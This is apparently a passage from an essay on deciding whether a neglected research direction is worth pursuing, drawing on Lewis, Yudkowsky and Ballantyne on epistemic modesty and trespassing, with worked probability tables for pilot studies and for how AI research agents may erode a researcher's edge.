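With 21 overconfident members, the group does better than with none, but those 21 are right less often than if they had imitated others. In a group of only 25, 21 would be too many, because just four people would benefit from what they revealed. Bernardo and Welch similarly find that the best proportion depends on the size of the group and the degree of overconfidence. They also conclude that overconfident people fail more often, and suggest that overconfidence persists partly because it benefits the group.

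A research field could gain more than it does in the model, because someone who tries an unworked direction reveals a belief and also produces results. But others can learn from those results only if they see them, and MIRI's secrecy limited how much they could learn from its failure. The model also gives no one a reason to trust their own optimism, because a researcher who knows that a direction will probably fail can reveal just as much by trying it, if a funder who wants the information will pay.

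## Tests that separate an advantage from overconfidence

A researcher who thinks they have found a good neglected direction usually knows that most colleagues disagree. They have to decide how much weight to give their own opinion and whether their supposed advantage is real.

### How much one's own opinion should count

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else equally likely to be right. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam still gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, since nothing favours one of them over the other. Adam can't tell any better than the outsider which of them is mistaken, so he should say 60% too. If Beatrice were a botanist,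 he should move most of the way to her view.

Lewis thinks most people who believe they have private evidence against the experts are wrong. The experts may know about the evidence and consider it too weak to mention, or it may be in a paper the newcomer hasn't read. He advises predicting what the experts would think if they heard the evidence, and adopting that view. Someone who finds a fault in the experts still has to show that their own judgment is more reliable. If political bias distorts economists' opinions, for example, an amateur who disagrees with them has to show that their own opinions are less biased, and that this makes up for knowing less economics.

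Averaging probabilities works badly when people hold different evidence, as Lewis acknowledges with an example from Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed and both land heads, but two people each see only one, and not the same one. Each says there is a 50% chance of two heads, so the average is also 50%. But anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero, so once they hear each other's answers, both can be certain that there are two heads. Similarly, colleagues' opinions of a research direction can't reflect measurements they have never seen. A researcher who has such measurements will learn more by showing them to colleagues than by averaging everyone's probabilities.

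A commenter on Lewis's post objects that deference can slow a whole group down. In the commenter's unpublished simulation, people guess a cow's weight one after another:

guess = D × (average of earlier guesses) + (1 − D) × (own estimate)

The average of 100 guesses will typically have a tenth of the error of one person's estimate if D is zero, but about two-thirds of it if D is 0.9, because the first guess still dominates. Lewis's solution is for everyone to keep two estimates. They tell others the one based on their own evidence, so the group keeps learning, but rely on the one that takes account of everybody's views. He also wants some people to work on unorthodox ideas that they expect to fail, because a community would never discover anything if everyone deferred.

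Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked modesty at about the same time in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His target was broader than Lewis's version, as a reader of Lewis's LessWrong post pointed out. Yudkowsky thinks modest people ignore most of what they know about their own reliability. For example, people who are dreaming often believe they are awake, so someone who considered only that they feel awake would have to allow a fair chance that they were asleep. But a person who is awake has much more evidence than that and should use it.

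In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that bad incentives can make institutions perform worse than the people in them, so disagreeing with an institution needn't mean claiming to be smarter than its members. He recommends judging each case separately and tracking the results. He once feared that his girlfriend had brain damage when she was having her first migraine. But he also cured his dandruff with an imported shampoo he found online, eight years after a dermatologist had given him a cream that didn't work.

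People can check whether they are awake, or whether a shampoo works, far more easily than they can check their judgment of an untried research direction. *Book review* (2017), a blogger's response to the book, adds that people who claim to see problems the average voter misses should have decent evidence that they are above average. Yudkowsky's example of good incentives was MIRI, whose donors freed its researchers from having to publish constantly. This distinguished MIRI from a university, but the programme it began in 2017 still failed.

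Lewis and Yudkowsky agree on more than it appears from their arguments. Yudkowsky thinks a realistic person will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and only after years of effort. Lewis grants that some contrarians do better than chance, but says even they are wrong more often than not. That record can be good enough for someone choosing a research project, if a success is worth several times the resources it takes.

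### Experts outside their own field

Someone whose edge comes from another discipline has a further reason to be cautious. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) discusses experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers found otherwise, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

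Most trespassing is less obvious. The question of what killed the dinosaurs draws on palaeontology, geology and climate science, and an expert in one of these subjects has only part of the evidence. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. Anyone hoping to benefit from an unusual combination of subjects will be working on a hybridized question.

Ballantyne considers several excuses for judging questions in another field and thinks they rarely succeed. Outsiders may say the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but they are badly placed to know. If they say their own evidence settles the question, it is odd that people still argue about it. They may say their skills carry over, but psychologists have found that skills often don't. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same structure. In another study, schoolchildren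 read that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and had to say how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that you add in problems like this.

These findings also help explain why good directions stay open. If people often fail to recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar setting, a field can overlook a useful method for decades, as statisticians did with Markov chain Monte Carlo. But a newcomer who thinks they have recognised such a problem may be applying a method that doesn't fit it.

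Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but nearly always lack a sense of whom to defer to and how cautiously to dissent, which comes from long experience in a field. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, makes a more basic objection: who gets to define the boundaries of expertise? Ballantyne's definition of experts partly answers this, because it depends on their evidence and skills, not their job titles. By that definition, a direction nobody has worked on may have no experts, only people with useful knowledge of related topics.

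Ballantyne also distinguishes investigating another field's question, which he thinks is often appropriate, from holding a confident opinion about it. A physicist can therefore study an alignment problem without being sure that everyone in alignment has misunderstood it. Ballantyne suggests that people should perhaps "never trespass alone", and should ask a colleague from the other field to test their ideas. But the outsider has to choose that colleague, and may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one.

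### Questions to ask about an edge

A researcher should be able to say what their edge is. Agustin Lebron, a former trader, has a similar rule for traders: if they can't explain an edge briefly, they probably don't have one. "We have 20 years of records from our own hospital" is a good answer, but "We think more clearly than other people" is a poor one because anyone can say it. This test can miss skill that is hard to describe, such as an experimenter's sense that a measurement has gone wrong. It is also too easy for fluent speakers to pass. AE Studio could briefly state its advantage in brain–computer interfaces, but its later alignment work made little visible use of them.

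The advantage should also explain why others left the direction alone. Ricki Heicklen, who teaches trading, argues that adverse selection is common outside financial markets too, and that people who find something desirable still available should ask why nobody else has taken it. For example, an almost empty carriage on a crowded train probably has something wrong with it.

It matters a great deal whether people rejected a research direction or never looked at it. Suppose 20% of directions are good, and anyone who examines one judges it correctly 70% of the time.

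| What happened before | Chance that the direction is good |
|---|---|
| Nobody examined it | 20% |
| One person examined it and passed it over | 10% |
| Three people independently passed it over | 2% |
| Equally likely that nobody or three people examined it | 16% |

If the three people had the same training and would all make the same mistake, they count as one.

A good explanation for neglect should predict something else that can be checked. Yudkowsky's example is babies in the United States who died of liver damage although a treatment called Omegaven might have saved them. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven in Boston, which is hard to explain if parents don't care much about newborns, as a cynic might say.

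It also helps to count the other people who have the same advantage. If each of them has a one in five chance of noticing a good direction and taking it up, the direction will stay untouched 33% of the time with five such people, but only 1% of the time with 20. The count can be too low because companies don't publish everything their staff can do, or too high because some people with the advantage, like the statisticians of 1970, won't see what it is good for.

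A researcher who claims private information can show it to an informed sceptic and see whether the sceptic's opinion changes. In a version Lewis describes, the researcher and a doubter hire an expert to read the argument. The doubter pays the fee if the expert is persuaded, and the researcher pays otherwise. If a bad idea has a 10% chance of persuading any one sceptic, a researcher who asks ten has a 65% chance of persuading at least one, so they should count everyone they asked. The test is less suitable for comparative advantage, which doesn't depend on changing the sceptic's mind about the direction.

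Another test is to make a prediction that people who disagree would bet against. Yudkowsky once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not discover the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the range of masses it might have. If the theory had started with a 90% chance of being right, and every mass in the range was equally likely, the chance of a discovery was still 47%. Yudkowsky thought the theorists were less reliable than that. Physicists found the particle in the remaining part of the range, and he made no more bets of that kind. A bet is useful only if its result depends on the supposed advantage. Someone can correctly predict that a new method will run faster and still be wrong that the speed matters. People who disagree may also decline a bet because the stake is too small to be worth the trouble.

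The last test is the researcher's record on earlier judgments of this kind. Suppose a skilled person's unusual ideas succeed 30% of the time and an ordinary person's succeed 10% of the time. Two successes in five attempts are about four times as likely for the skilled person, while no successes are about three and a half times as likely for the ordinary one, so even a short record is useful. But if Yudkowsky is right that people make at most two major advances in a lifetime, nobody will have a long record of judging whole directions. Researchers can make smaller predictions more often, such as which experiments will work, and write them down in advance so that they don't remember only the successes. The record should also come from the same field as the new idea. Ballantyne compares the outsider to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without ever having studied it, and who should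 have to prove it by playing.

### A short pilot before a long project

People will often still disagree about a direction's chances after considering these questions. But they may agree on what to do next if a short, inexpensive study can show whether the full project is worth pursuing.

Suppose a project takes 24 months and pays 100 if the direction is good and nothing if it is bad. Safe work pays 1 a month. The first two months of the project can serve as a pilot, which 80% of good directions and 10% of bad ones pass. If the pilot fails, the researcher does safe work for the remaining 22 months. With p for the chance that the direction is good,

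value of starting with a pilot = 100 × 0.8p + 22 × [0.2p + 0.9 × (1 − p)]

The table uses the earlier estimates for unexplained neglect, 10% for a researcher with modest evidence and 36% for one with strong evidence.

| Chance that the direction is good | Commit to the full project | Safe work | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 24 | 26.3 |
| 36% | 36 | 24 | 43.1 |

Without the pilot, the modest researcher would choose safe work and the confident one would commit to the full project. If the pilot is available, both should run it. Continuing afterwards is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 22%, since 22 months of safe work yield 22. Both should therefore continue after a pass, which raises the modest researcher's estimate to 47% and the confident one's to 82%, and stop after a failure, which lowers the estimates to 2% and 11%. A researcher who puts the chance of success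 at 36% when it is really 10% loses nothing by being overconfident, provided they run the pilot and abide by the result.

The pilot is the best choice for any estimate between about 6.5% and 56%. Even someone who follows Lewis closely may end up with an estimate in this range. If a researcher gives a direction a 60% chance and five equally competent colleagues each give it 5%, the average is 14%, which is enough to justify two months' work.

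Acting on the result may be the hardest part, as it was for the Canadian inventors whom experts told to stop. If the modest researcher would ignore half of all failed pilots, starting one is worth only 18, less than safe work. The researcher also has to resist making the test too easy. If 30% of bad directions pass instead of 10%, the pilot is worth 22 to the modest researcher, who should then stay with safe work. Setting the pass mark in advance and having somebody else judge the result would help with both problems.

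People can also spend too long preparing. Yudkowsky once spent about two months writing a lesson on how to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to improvise one with volunteers straight away. The lesson failed when somebody taught it. He concluded that he should always test a rough version first, even if he expects it to fail. In the example, the modest researcher can spend at most about four and a half months on the pilot.

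### When no informative pilot exists

Some directions can't be tested without a lot of time or money. A study of whether a treatment prevents dementia may need ten years of follow-up, and an experiment may need an expensive instrument before it produces any data. In AI, a problem that appears only in very large models won't show up in a small one. In mathematics, half a proof may look equally promising whether or not it can be completed.

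A researcher also learns little from a pilot if good and bad directions look alike at first. In the earlier illustration based on MIRI, 90% of good programmes and 60% of bad ones still seemed exciting after three years. Even if excitement could be measured in two months, a pilot based on it would be worth 17 to the modest researcher and 39 to the confident one. The modest researcher should then choose safe work, while the confident one should go ahead.

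When there is no useful pilot, the full project is worth more than safe work only if its chance of success is above 24%, so it matters whether the right estimate is 10% or 36%. A researcher may be unable to find out in two months whether the direction is good, but they can find out whether anyone has tried it before, whether others have the same data, and what an informed sceptic thinks. If the estimate remains uncertain, they can look for a funder who will bear the loss, or work on the direction part-time alongside safer work.

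### How long an edge lasts when AI does research

An advantage has to last until the project is finished, and AI systems that do research may make it disappear sooner. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI agents as alignment researchers, the agents beat ideas that came from 28 people. This suggests that agents can now compete with experienced people at finding training methods, at least when a test can score each attempt. Anthropic cautions that the study was not a direct comparison, so it doesn't show that the agents are better researchers than people.

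The 24-month example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a fixed chance each month that someone else, perhaps with the help of AI, gets the result first, and that coming second is worth nothing. For the confident researcher, who puts the chance that the direction is good at 36%, the values become:

| Monthly chance of being overtaken | Chance of still being first after 24 months | Commit to the full project | Pilot first |
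|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 36 | 43 |
| 2% | 62% | 22 | 32 |
| 5% | 29% | 11 | 23 |

Safe work still yields 24. At 2% a month the researcher should start with a pilot, but at 5% even the pilot isn't worth running. These figures overstate the loss for anyone who cares more about the answer than about who finds it. But the researcher adds little by getting a result only slightly before somebody else would have.

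AI is likely to erode some advantages faster than others. A language model trained on the published literature of both physics and statistics already has some of the knowledge that Neal spent years acquiring. Knowing two published subjects may therefore become less valuable than holding records nobody else can read, and the owner of those records may also need less help from specialists to analyse them. Access to the best models already gives a lead of only months. AI's effect on the ability to notice worthwhile questions is harder to predict, because nobody can score answers until someone has asked the question.

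The same AI tools can also help the researcher who has the advantage. If AI cuts the pilot from two months to two weeks, the minimum chance of success that makes the pilot worthwhile falls from 6.5% to 4.5%. If AI also cuts the whole project to 12 months, the confident researcher facing a 5% monthly chance of being overtaken can expect about 19 from committing to it, compared with 12 from safe work over the same period.
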